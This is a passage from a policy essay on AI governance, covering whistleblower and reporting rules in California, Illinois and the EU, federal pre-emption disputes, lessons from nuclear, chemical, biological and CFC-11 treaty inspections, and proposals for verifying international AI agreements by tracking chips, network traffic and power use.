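An employee may know about a breach that none of these documents mentions, but reporting it could end their career. SB 53 protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who finds a hidden test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how Illinois also protects employees and requires confidential channels. New York relies largely on its general labour law.

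The EU opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can all use it anonymously. An engineer at the invented company's data centre abroad could therefore write to Brussels without giving a name. If the company identified the engineer, though, the engineer would probably have to rely on the labour law of the country where the data centre stands. Legal protection for whistleblowers is thus weakest where regulators also have the least direct access.

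### Breaches that fall between the laws

All four laws use computing power to decide which models they cover. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations comes under the European rules for systemic risk but under none of the state laws. A developer may also be able to reach a dangerous capability with less computing power than either threshold by distilling a stronger model. Europe partly remedies this by letting a panel of 60 independent experts alert the Commission to a smaller model, which the Commission may then designate as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

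The revenue threshold has a similar weakness. Under the state laws, a company with a powerful model and $100 million in revenue must report incidents but doesn't need a safety framework. This spares young companies some paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

American authorities get more information about models that companies use only internally than the European dispute might suggest. California and Illinois both require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use. In Illinois, these go to the emergency management agency (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026). But the agency gets the company's own assessment and, unlike the Commission, has no power to examine the model.

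Open-weight models cause a different problem. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a systemic-risk model from the AI Act, as Arab48 points out. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw such a model, and download sites might remove it, but existing copies would still work. If the developer also has no office, staff or paying customers in Europe, a fine would be hard to collect. The Act requires foreign companies with such models to appoint a representative in the EU, but that only gives officials someone to contact and doesn't provide assets they could seize.

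Regulators may also hold different parts of the evidence. Suppose the Commission examines the invented company's model and finds that its safety tests went worse than the company claimed in California. California's Attorney General could sue over the false claim, but may never see the evidence. The Commission must protect trade secrets in its files, and the AI Act lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality agreement. California can pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but its law doesn't mention foreign authorities. This secrecy makes companies more willing to open their files, for the reasons in Coe and Vaynman's model, but it also keeps them from learning whether their competitors have followed the rules.

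### China's filing rules

China regulates services offered to the public rather than models above a certain size. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials therefore see a public chatbot much earlier than an American state would, and can keep it off the market. The assessment deals heavily with political and other forbidden content, so foreign governments learn little from it about whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The rules also exclude research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover a powerful model used only inside a laboratory.

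### Would developers move away?

A company can avoid some of these laws by moving, but moving only its legal seat would help very little. Europe's duties apply to companies that sell there, so the hypothetical company would have to give up its European customers to avoid them. If it made a profit of $120 million on its $300 million of European sales, leaving would make sense only if compliance cost more than $120 million. A small firm with $1 million of sales in a state might well leave because of legal fees alone. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned that inconsistent rules could make some services withdraw from states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

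The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European market's influence on companies elsewhere the "Brussels effect". Companies tend to follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere if making separate versions would cost too much. This applies to testing a model for dangerous capabilities, because the developer tests the model once and sells it in many places. It doesn't apply to chatbot filters, which a company can switch on in France and off in Texas. A developer can also launch later in Europe, which delays the law's effect there and means people elsewhere use a model that may not have met the European standard.

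Market pull works only on companies that want to sell. A developer that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one could do that work in a country without rules and lose no customers. A developer's home government can also use its leverage over the EU to push back against enforcement. Bloomberg notes that proceedings against two American companies could raise tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

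### The dispute over federal pre-emption

A federal law could also override the state laws, which is called pre-emption, and much of the technology industry wants this for AI. Its best argument is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. A company shouldn't have to explain one incident to three offices with three deadlines, and a disaster wouldn't stop at a state border. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue, based on the assumption that AI would spread faster. The frontier laws are also poor examples of a burdensome patchwork, since they share a template and put their heaviest duties on companies that can afford lawyers.

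Supporters of state law reply that Congress hasn't passed anything to replace it. If Congress blocked state laws without setting its own rules, American developers would no longer be bound by the only statutes that require them to publish and follow a safety framework. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he also told Keith's panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. On frontier models, the two sides disagree more about what should happen before a strong federal law exists than about who should eventually regulate.

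The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law.

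Pressure from Washington can stop a state from legislating even without federal pre-emption. Fiefia's bill would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

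The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would bar states from placing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the three frontier laws. In November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal floor instead, which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. For example, a federal deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline, while Illinois could keep its audit requirements if they were stricter than the federal ones. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective when one has better audits and the other requires faster reports.

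Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and take control in January, but their 56 senators fall short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. In the meantime the state laws remain valid, and neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC has won a court ruling against them.

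## What have treaty inspectorates detected, and what have they missed?

National laws reach a foreign developer mainly through the markets where it sells. Governments use treaties to restrain one another directly, and they have spent decades checking compliance with treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on gases that destroy the ozone layer. The record of those checks is biased because the only breaches it includes are those that inspectors found or that a war or a defector later exposed. We can therefore learn more from it about how inspections fail than about how often they fail.

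### Nuclear material that never entered the books

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate. Its checks, known as safeguards, began as a kind of bookkeeping. As Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes, a plant submits an itemised list of its nuclear material, giving the type, quantity, form and location of each item. Inspectors compare the list with their own measurements and calculate

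material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If nothing is missing and every measurement is perfect, the answer is zero. Between inspectors' visits, cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved anything.

The IAEA sets its detection targets in "significant quantities", meaning roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors also have to detect a loss before the state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA allows about one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is nearly ready to use, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

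These targets are hard to meet at large plants by bookkeeping alone. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the yearly balance has a typical error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, inspectors can raise the alarm only when more than about 130 kilograms seem to be missing. If somebody steals 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm is about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nothing is stolen. A thief would have to take about 260 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs, to make an alarm 95 per cent likely. The IAEA therefore draws up balances more often at such plants and relies heavily on cameras, seals and on-site inspectors.

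Inspections had a worse limitation in Iraq, where they missed a nuclear weapons programme because, in practice, inspectors looked only at what the state had declared. Before 1991, they regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong. They were right about the declared material, but Iraq was also developing several ways to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings on the same site. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search wherever they liked only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In June 1991, they chased a convoy leaving a base at Fallujah and photographed enrichment equipment on the trucks while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

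The following year, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors discovered within months that this was false. One isotope in plutonium slowly decays into americium, and chemical separation removes the americium. The amount in a sample therefore shows how long ago the separation took place. The IAEA's samples gave several dates, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once. The samples did not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for a bomb.

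After American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites in North Korea, the IAEA demanded in February 1993 to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The IAEA's members responded to these two cases with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of enrichment or reprocessing. But the protocol is voluntary, so a state that is hiding nuclear activities can decline it.

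Iran's case shows how much an inspectorate's effect depends on what other states do with its findings. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had violated its obligations. The IAEA can't punish states, so its 35-member board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was complying. Iran thus lost the reward for compliance without a breach or even a false alarm, and it gradually stopped complying too.

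In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors had known the weight of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent almost to the kilogram, but after losing access they could no longer verify where it was. The stock weighed about 440 kilograms and contained roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

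### CFC-11, a breach visible in the air

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to report how much of each ozone-destroying chemical they produce, but has no standing body of inspectors to visit factories. One of these chemicals, CFC-11, was widely used in insulating foam. Countries had agreed to end its production by 2010, and their reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment each measure CFC-11 through a network of remote sites around the world. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly as the foam ran out, and the concentration in the air to drop faster and faster. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in concentration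 had slowed by about half, from 2.1 parts per trillion a year in 2002–2012 to 1.0 in 2015–2017.

Emissions of CFC-11 can be roughly estimated from how slowly the amount in the atmosphere declines. In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes, of which about one part in 57, or some 94,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. The total fell by only about 24,000 tonnes a year, so about 70,000 tonnes of new emissions must have entered the air annually. Montzka and colleagues used a fuller version of this method and estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

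They then looked for explanations other than unreported production. The gas might have been breaking down more slowly, or air might have been moving differently between the upper and lower atmosphere, but their simulations suggested that such changes could account for at most half of the estimated increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 per cent, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that. Faster leaks from old foam seemed an improbable cause because the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years, so unreported production remained the most likely explanation.

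Nobody yet knew who was responsible, just as the developers in the earlier example can see a rise in AI-assisted attacks but not whose model the attackers used. A clue came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. After 2012, its autumn readings of CFC-11 began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed the search with stations much closer to the source, in South Korea and Japan. The method combines readings of polluted air with a reconstruction of the path the air took. Suppose air that has crossed only province A arrives with 6 parts per trillion more CFC-11 than clean air, while air that has crossed only province B arrives with no extra. Researchers can then identify A as the source without visiting it. With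 thousands of readings, a computer can look for the pattern of emissions across a region that best explains them.

This method traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the quantities.

| Period | World emissions of CFC-11, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
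| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) attributes about 60 per cent of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, with a margin of error of 40 percentage points either way. Nobody has identified where the rest came from, because few parts of the world are close enough to a monitoring station for their emissions to be traced. A factory upwind of a station was therefore much easier to trace than one elsewhere.

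Air measurements could trace CFC-11 emissions to a province but not to a company. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to the foam makers and obtained evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using the gas. Chinese officials checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found the gas in raw materials at ten of them, China Daily reported. They also destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes.

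That seizure equals about a quarter of 1 per cent of one year's extra emissions. Production was probably larger than emissions, because much of the CFC-11 stays in the foam for years. The trade news site Cooling Post quoted Clare Perry of EIA as saying that China had found only three small production sites, which couldn't account for the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year estimated by the protocol's technical experts. Inspectors found far less production than atmospheric measurements implied. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) supports the conclusion that someone there was making CFC-11, because emissions of carbon tetrachloride, from which factories make it, and of CFC-12, a common by-product, had changed in a similar way.

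World emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) think tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the drop, and they rule out the pandemic because the drop came before it. Publicity seems to have helped, since world emissions were still high in 2018, when the first findings appeared. But nobody knows what would have happened without the publicity, and emissions from eastern China had started to decline slightly earlier.

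The main consequences for China were embarrassment and pressure to act. In a paper circulated through UNEP, the UN's environment programme, China promised the other parties heavier fines for illegal producers. The embarrassment and pressure may have been enough because the government had little to gain from cheap illegal foam. The air measurements can't show whether officials knew about the factories. In Putnam's terms, the illegal production may have been an involuntary defection by a state that failed to control its own companies.

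The first public report came five years after emissions began rising in 2013. The ozone layer could withstand that delay. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions will set back its recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide. With the same delay, a forbidden AI model would be in use for years before anyone complained.

Monitoring can also detect excess emissions without showing who is responsible. According to the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), measured emissions of another gas, HFC-23, exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023, about the same gap as in 2022. The gap remains unexplained. EIA (2025) argues that the CFC-11 case exposed weaknesses in the protocol's institutions, and questions whether they are fit to deal with gases of this kind.

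### An inspection that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stronger inspectorate on paper than any of the other treaties here. Its 193 members must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. They must also declare industrial plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals, and the OPCW routinely inspects some of them.

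Undeclared sites can be checked through challenge inspections. Any member that suspects another can request one, inspectors can arrive at 12 hours' notice, and, as Wasil and colleagues note, the suspected state can't refuse. It can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the suspicion. The treaty lets three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council block a request they consider abusive. As of 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection.

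A state that requests a challenge inspection takes a risk. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is hiding weapons at a site, and that inspectors would find any weapons there half the time. The inspection then has only a 30 per cent chance of finding anything. If it finds nothing, there is still about a 43 per cent chance that the rival is hiding weapons there, but the rival can claim that inspectors have cleared it. The accuser may also have revealed a source of intelligence and invited a retaliatory request. The threat of such inspections may deter cheating, but it becomes less believable over time if no state ever requests one.

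The best-known breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention came to light when the weapons were used. Syria joined the convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and the OPCW verified their destruction. But inspectors found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none, and Syria repeatedly revised its declaration. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun.

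Syria's declaration then helped identify the culprit. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW compared impurities in the sarin with samples of the stock that Syria handed over, and concluded that a key ingredient had most likely come from that stock. They held the Syrian government responsible. Within weeks, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The OPCW later formed its own team to identify attackers, and in 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights.

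Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients almost certainly left the Syrian government with fewer weapons to use. But the OPCW could certify only the destruction of what Syria had declared. Its inspectors gained much wider access after the Assad government fell in December 2024, and in 2025 the organisation said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme.

### A treaty without inspectors

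The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Its members share some information voluntarily, and a state that suspects another of a violation can raise the matter with that state or complain to the UN Security Council.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it violated the treaty by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but other Western experts found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the site.

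Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then visited Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and the strip matched the wind direction on a single day. Much the same reasoning later located the source of CFC-11, but Meselson's team could apply it only when the government let them in, 13 years after the leak.

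Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification has undermined the Biological Weapons Convention, and that inspection powers have been vital to the IAEA and the OPCW. The comparison only partly supports them. Inspectors limited to declared sites, like those who visited Iraq before 1991, would probably have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme too. The right to visit Sverdlovsk promptly in 1979 might have exposed it. Governments later negotiated an inspection protocol for biological weapons, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn its companies' secrets.

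### How the four compare

| | Signal of a breach | Access | Attribution | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Missing or undeclared material, and traces that experts can date | Declared sites; more under the Additional Protocol | Usually clear, since the evidence comes from a particular state's territory | Sanctions on Iran and North Korea; North Korea still built a bomb |
| Montreal Protocol (CFC-11) | A gas that spreads through the whole atmosphere | None needed to detect it; China inspected its own factories | Over half to eastern China, with a wide margin of error | Publicity and tougher enforcement at home; emissions fell |
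| Chemical Weapons Convention | Residues, impurities and the victims of attacks | Routine visits; challenge inspections unused | Chemical match with Syria's own stock | Loss of voting rights |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little except leaks and informers | None by right | Defectors, then a map of the victims | None under the treaty |

The IAEA exposed North Korea's false declaration by analysing its own samples, and scientists outside the treaty system detected the CFC-11 emissions. War in Iraq, an Iranian exile group and a Soviet defector each revealed more than routine inspection had. These cases are famous rather than representative, but they suggest an inspectorate needs ways to receive tips and the right to follow them up at short notice.

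Inspectors' access also proved less durable than the treaties implied. Besides Iran and North Korea, Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections in 2022 under New START, its treaty with the United States on long-range nuclear weapons. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but without inspections each found it harder to confirm that the other was doing so. CFC-11 monitoring didn't have this weakness, because China could not stop stations in South Korea and Japan from sampling the air.

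The consequences of detection varied with what the state stood to lose by complying. China lost little by closing foam factories in the CFC-11 case, whereas North Korea regarded nuclear weapons as protection for its regime and kept them despite decades of sanctions. A government that expects AI to decide its military future may behave more like North Korea than China.

### Which nuclear tools carry over to AI

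Krawec asks which of the IAEA's individual tools might work for AI, setting aside the objection, often made by critics, that a nuclear-style agency is a poor analogy. She lists 24 tools and judges each by its technical difficulty, whether it needs several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | Possible version for AI | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
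|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public database of model releases, research papers, leaks, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish extra details, such as summaries of computing use and the results of attacks on their own models | Medium |
| Physical inventory list | Data centres confidentially declare their chips and other hardware | Low |

The IAEA's database searches the web by keyword for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and updates twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts then spend from five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they cover. Krawec rates this approach highly because an independent research group could build something similar for AI without permission from any government or developer. Voluntary reporting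 depends on the companies' goodwill, though many already publish documents on each model's abilities and risks. An inventory list needs a central authority that can demand it, and none exists.

These ratings are Krawec's own judgements of how easily somebody could introduce each tool, not how many breaches it would find. The tools that are easiest to introduce may find the fewest breaches. A developer that hides a training run won't report it voluntarily, and may leave little for a database to collect. Still, public information can point inspectors to the right place, as the exile group's disclosure about Iran did. The IAEA never relies on one tool. It compares what a state reports, what its inspectors measure, and what it learns elsewhere, and Krawec recommends the same combination for AI.

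Material accounting might work better for chips than for plutonium in one respect, because chips can be counted exactly. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, scraps 3,000 and sells 5,000, it should have 112,000 left. A count of 111,200 means that 800 are missing, whereas a plutonium shortfall of the same proportion could fall within a 1 per cent measurement error. Inspectors would still have to check that the scrapped chips were destroyed, and the balance would omit any chips that nobody declared.

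An equivalent of the significant quantity would be harder to find. Suppose an agreement forbids unapproved training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A secret run lasting 100 days would need about 29,000 chips, so 800 missing chips would be no immediate cause for alarm. To detect such a run in time, inspectors would have to count chips more often than every 100 days. But if better training methods halved the computing power needed for the same capability, 14,500 chips would be enough. The IAEA has kept its 8-kilogram threshold for decades, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to revise its figure constantly.

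Other nuclear methods depend on properties that AI lacks. Krawec notes that many of the IAEA's tools rely on measuring nuclear material. Inspectors can find particles from enrichment on a plant's walls years later, and can determine plutonium's age from the material itself, but training a model leaves no comparable residue on a building. An inventory can show that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, but it would not show that someone had copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original in place.

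## What could inspectors of an international AI agreement observe?

Most proposals for checking an international AI agreement monitor compute, the computing power used to train or run models, because training a model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them, and weeks or months of electricity. Developers also need data and algorithms, but those can be carried out of the building on a portable drive, and training leaves no residue behind. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that AI chips outperform other hardware by so much that they will stay central however the technology changes.

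Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. With staff at a handful of factories, an inspectorate could list nearly every new chip before it reached a customer. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

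Big training runs are also hard to fit into a small space. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example, which complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, draw about 29 megawatts and need a large cooling plant. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps large American data centers using satellite images, building permits and other local documents.

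### From a chip count to the work itself

Suppose an agreement requires countries to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. Country A declares one data centre with 40,000 AI chips, and no run above the limit in the past 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors, in effect breaks the inspectors' task into four questions:

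- Did the chips do the work that Country A declared?
- Does that work follow the rules?
- Did the same chips do anything else?
- Does Country A have other chips that it didn't declare?

To take inventory, inspectors would first compare Country A's declaration with the records of chip makers and exporters, and ask about any chips that were sent there but not declared. They would then visit the site, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could move chips out unobserved between visits. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start doing this immediately if countries let them in. Their report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

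The count alone can't rule out a breach. In 90 days, 40,000 chips can provide 86.4 million chip-hours, and a run at the limit takes about 69 million, so the site could have completed one. Country A therefore has to account for how its chips were used. If inspectors confirm declared jobs that used 90 per cent of those chip-hours, the remaining 8.6 million are about an eighth of what a run at the limit needs, so Country A can't have done one there that quarter.

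However, nine sites like this one together, or one site over nine quarters, would have enough unexplained time for an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a safety margin, such as checking each part of the task against half the overall limit.

Inspectors can confirm a declared job by repeating it and comparing the results. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes a computer in a secure room that reruns one sampled question to a model. It compares a hash of the answer (a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change) with the hash recorded during the original exchange. Only a signed message leaves the room, stating whether the exchange was within the treaty and whether the hashes matched.

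### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. A complete layer would by itself let inspectors answer all four questions, so they could still catch a breach if another layer failed. The table follows their July 2025 assessment.

| Layer | What it observes | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed log of what each chip ran | Work on chips without the features, or with features that somebody has tampered with | Basic versions are common but probably hackable; insecure chips may need replacing |
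| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Chips without a tap, and work that analysts can't yet match to the traffic | Devices and methods of analysis both need development |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | How hard the chips worked in total | Small jobs that fit within the margin of error | Could go onto existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Projects with few and loyal staff | Could start soon |
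| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | People who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informers, hacked systems | Unclear, and other countries can't easily check the findings | States already do it |

The layers that rely on people could start first, but they are less independent than the table suggests. In the earlier example, three independent sources that each revealed 30 per cent of breaches together revealed about 66 per cent. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depended on the same few insiders being willing to talk, they could together reveal little more than 30 per cent.

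The first three layers exist mostly as designs. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around these layers until research has advanced substantially. Their paper had not been formally peer reviewed. China might also doubt a security feature that an American company had built into a chip, since the company could have left itself a way past it. Taps and sensors have an advantage here because they are external devices, which both sides could examine before installation.

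### When inspectors can replace unfinished technology

The Oxford and MIRI reports differ on how soon an agreement could work. In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. In the MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many agreements is probably feasible even if governments need them very soon. Both teams accept that much of the technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an early start because they assume strong political will, and they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

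Inspectors might be able to verify a future chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it responds to servers in known places, as long as nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Until such chips exist, inspectors can count current chips and leave cameras to monitor them.

Physical access can also help show what the chips are doing. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a slow connection between the group and everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, but it would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but wouldn't need to read any code. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to require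 only minor changes to existing technology.

States have accepted intrusive access before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left (Uppsala University, 2026). A missile is large enough to recognise on a truck, but an inspector in a data centre can count chips and trace cables without learning what the chips are calculating. Access can therefore replace only some of the missing technology. It also increases the risk of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman identified as an obstacle to arms control.

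Harack and colleagues plan for countries that worry a great deal about that risk. They assume that armed forces and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover it. They also assume that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work under easier ones. Theirs requires purpose-built monitoring devices in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides have checked.

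They are less hopeful about some other agreements. They think that with five years of effort, states might be able to verify a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, but could still check rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. But states could already verify a promise to pool resources for a shared project, because the members of a joint institution can see how it uses those resources.

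The reports aren't fully independent. Scher is an author of both, and Miles Brundage is an author of the Oxford report and Baker's paper.

### Trials of the hardware

In at least one practical trial, reported by Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features that some AI chips already have. The pilot suggests that willing partners can test a model without revealing confidential information about it, but Baker and colleagues expect the current features to fail against a hostile state.

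Several newer designs use network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster of chips and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of the traffic, which the inspectors keep while the operator stores the data itself. The inspectors can later choose a stretch of traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data match the hashes and the declared work. If the operator altered the data after learning which stretch the inspectors had chosen, the data would no longer match the hashes.

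In the related working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the sealed facility repeats the calculations on more than one system and compares the results, so neither country has to trust the other's processors.

*Fides*, an anonymous software project that simulates such a tap, summarises a status report by Amodo Design, a firm building prototypes. According to that summary, four strands of the engineering work were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. *Fides* uses simulated data, so its results don't show that a physical tap would work. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the developer Cankaya reports that people working on these devices have mostly agreed on what a minimum version should do.

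If the work takes about five years, governments that wait for a treaty before starting it will have to rely on inspectors and spies until it is finished. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

### What 230 samples can show

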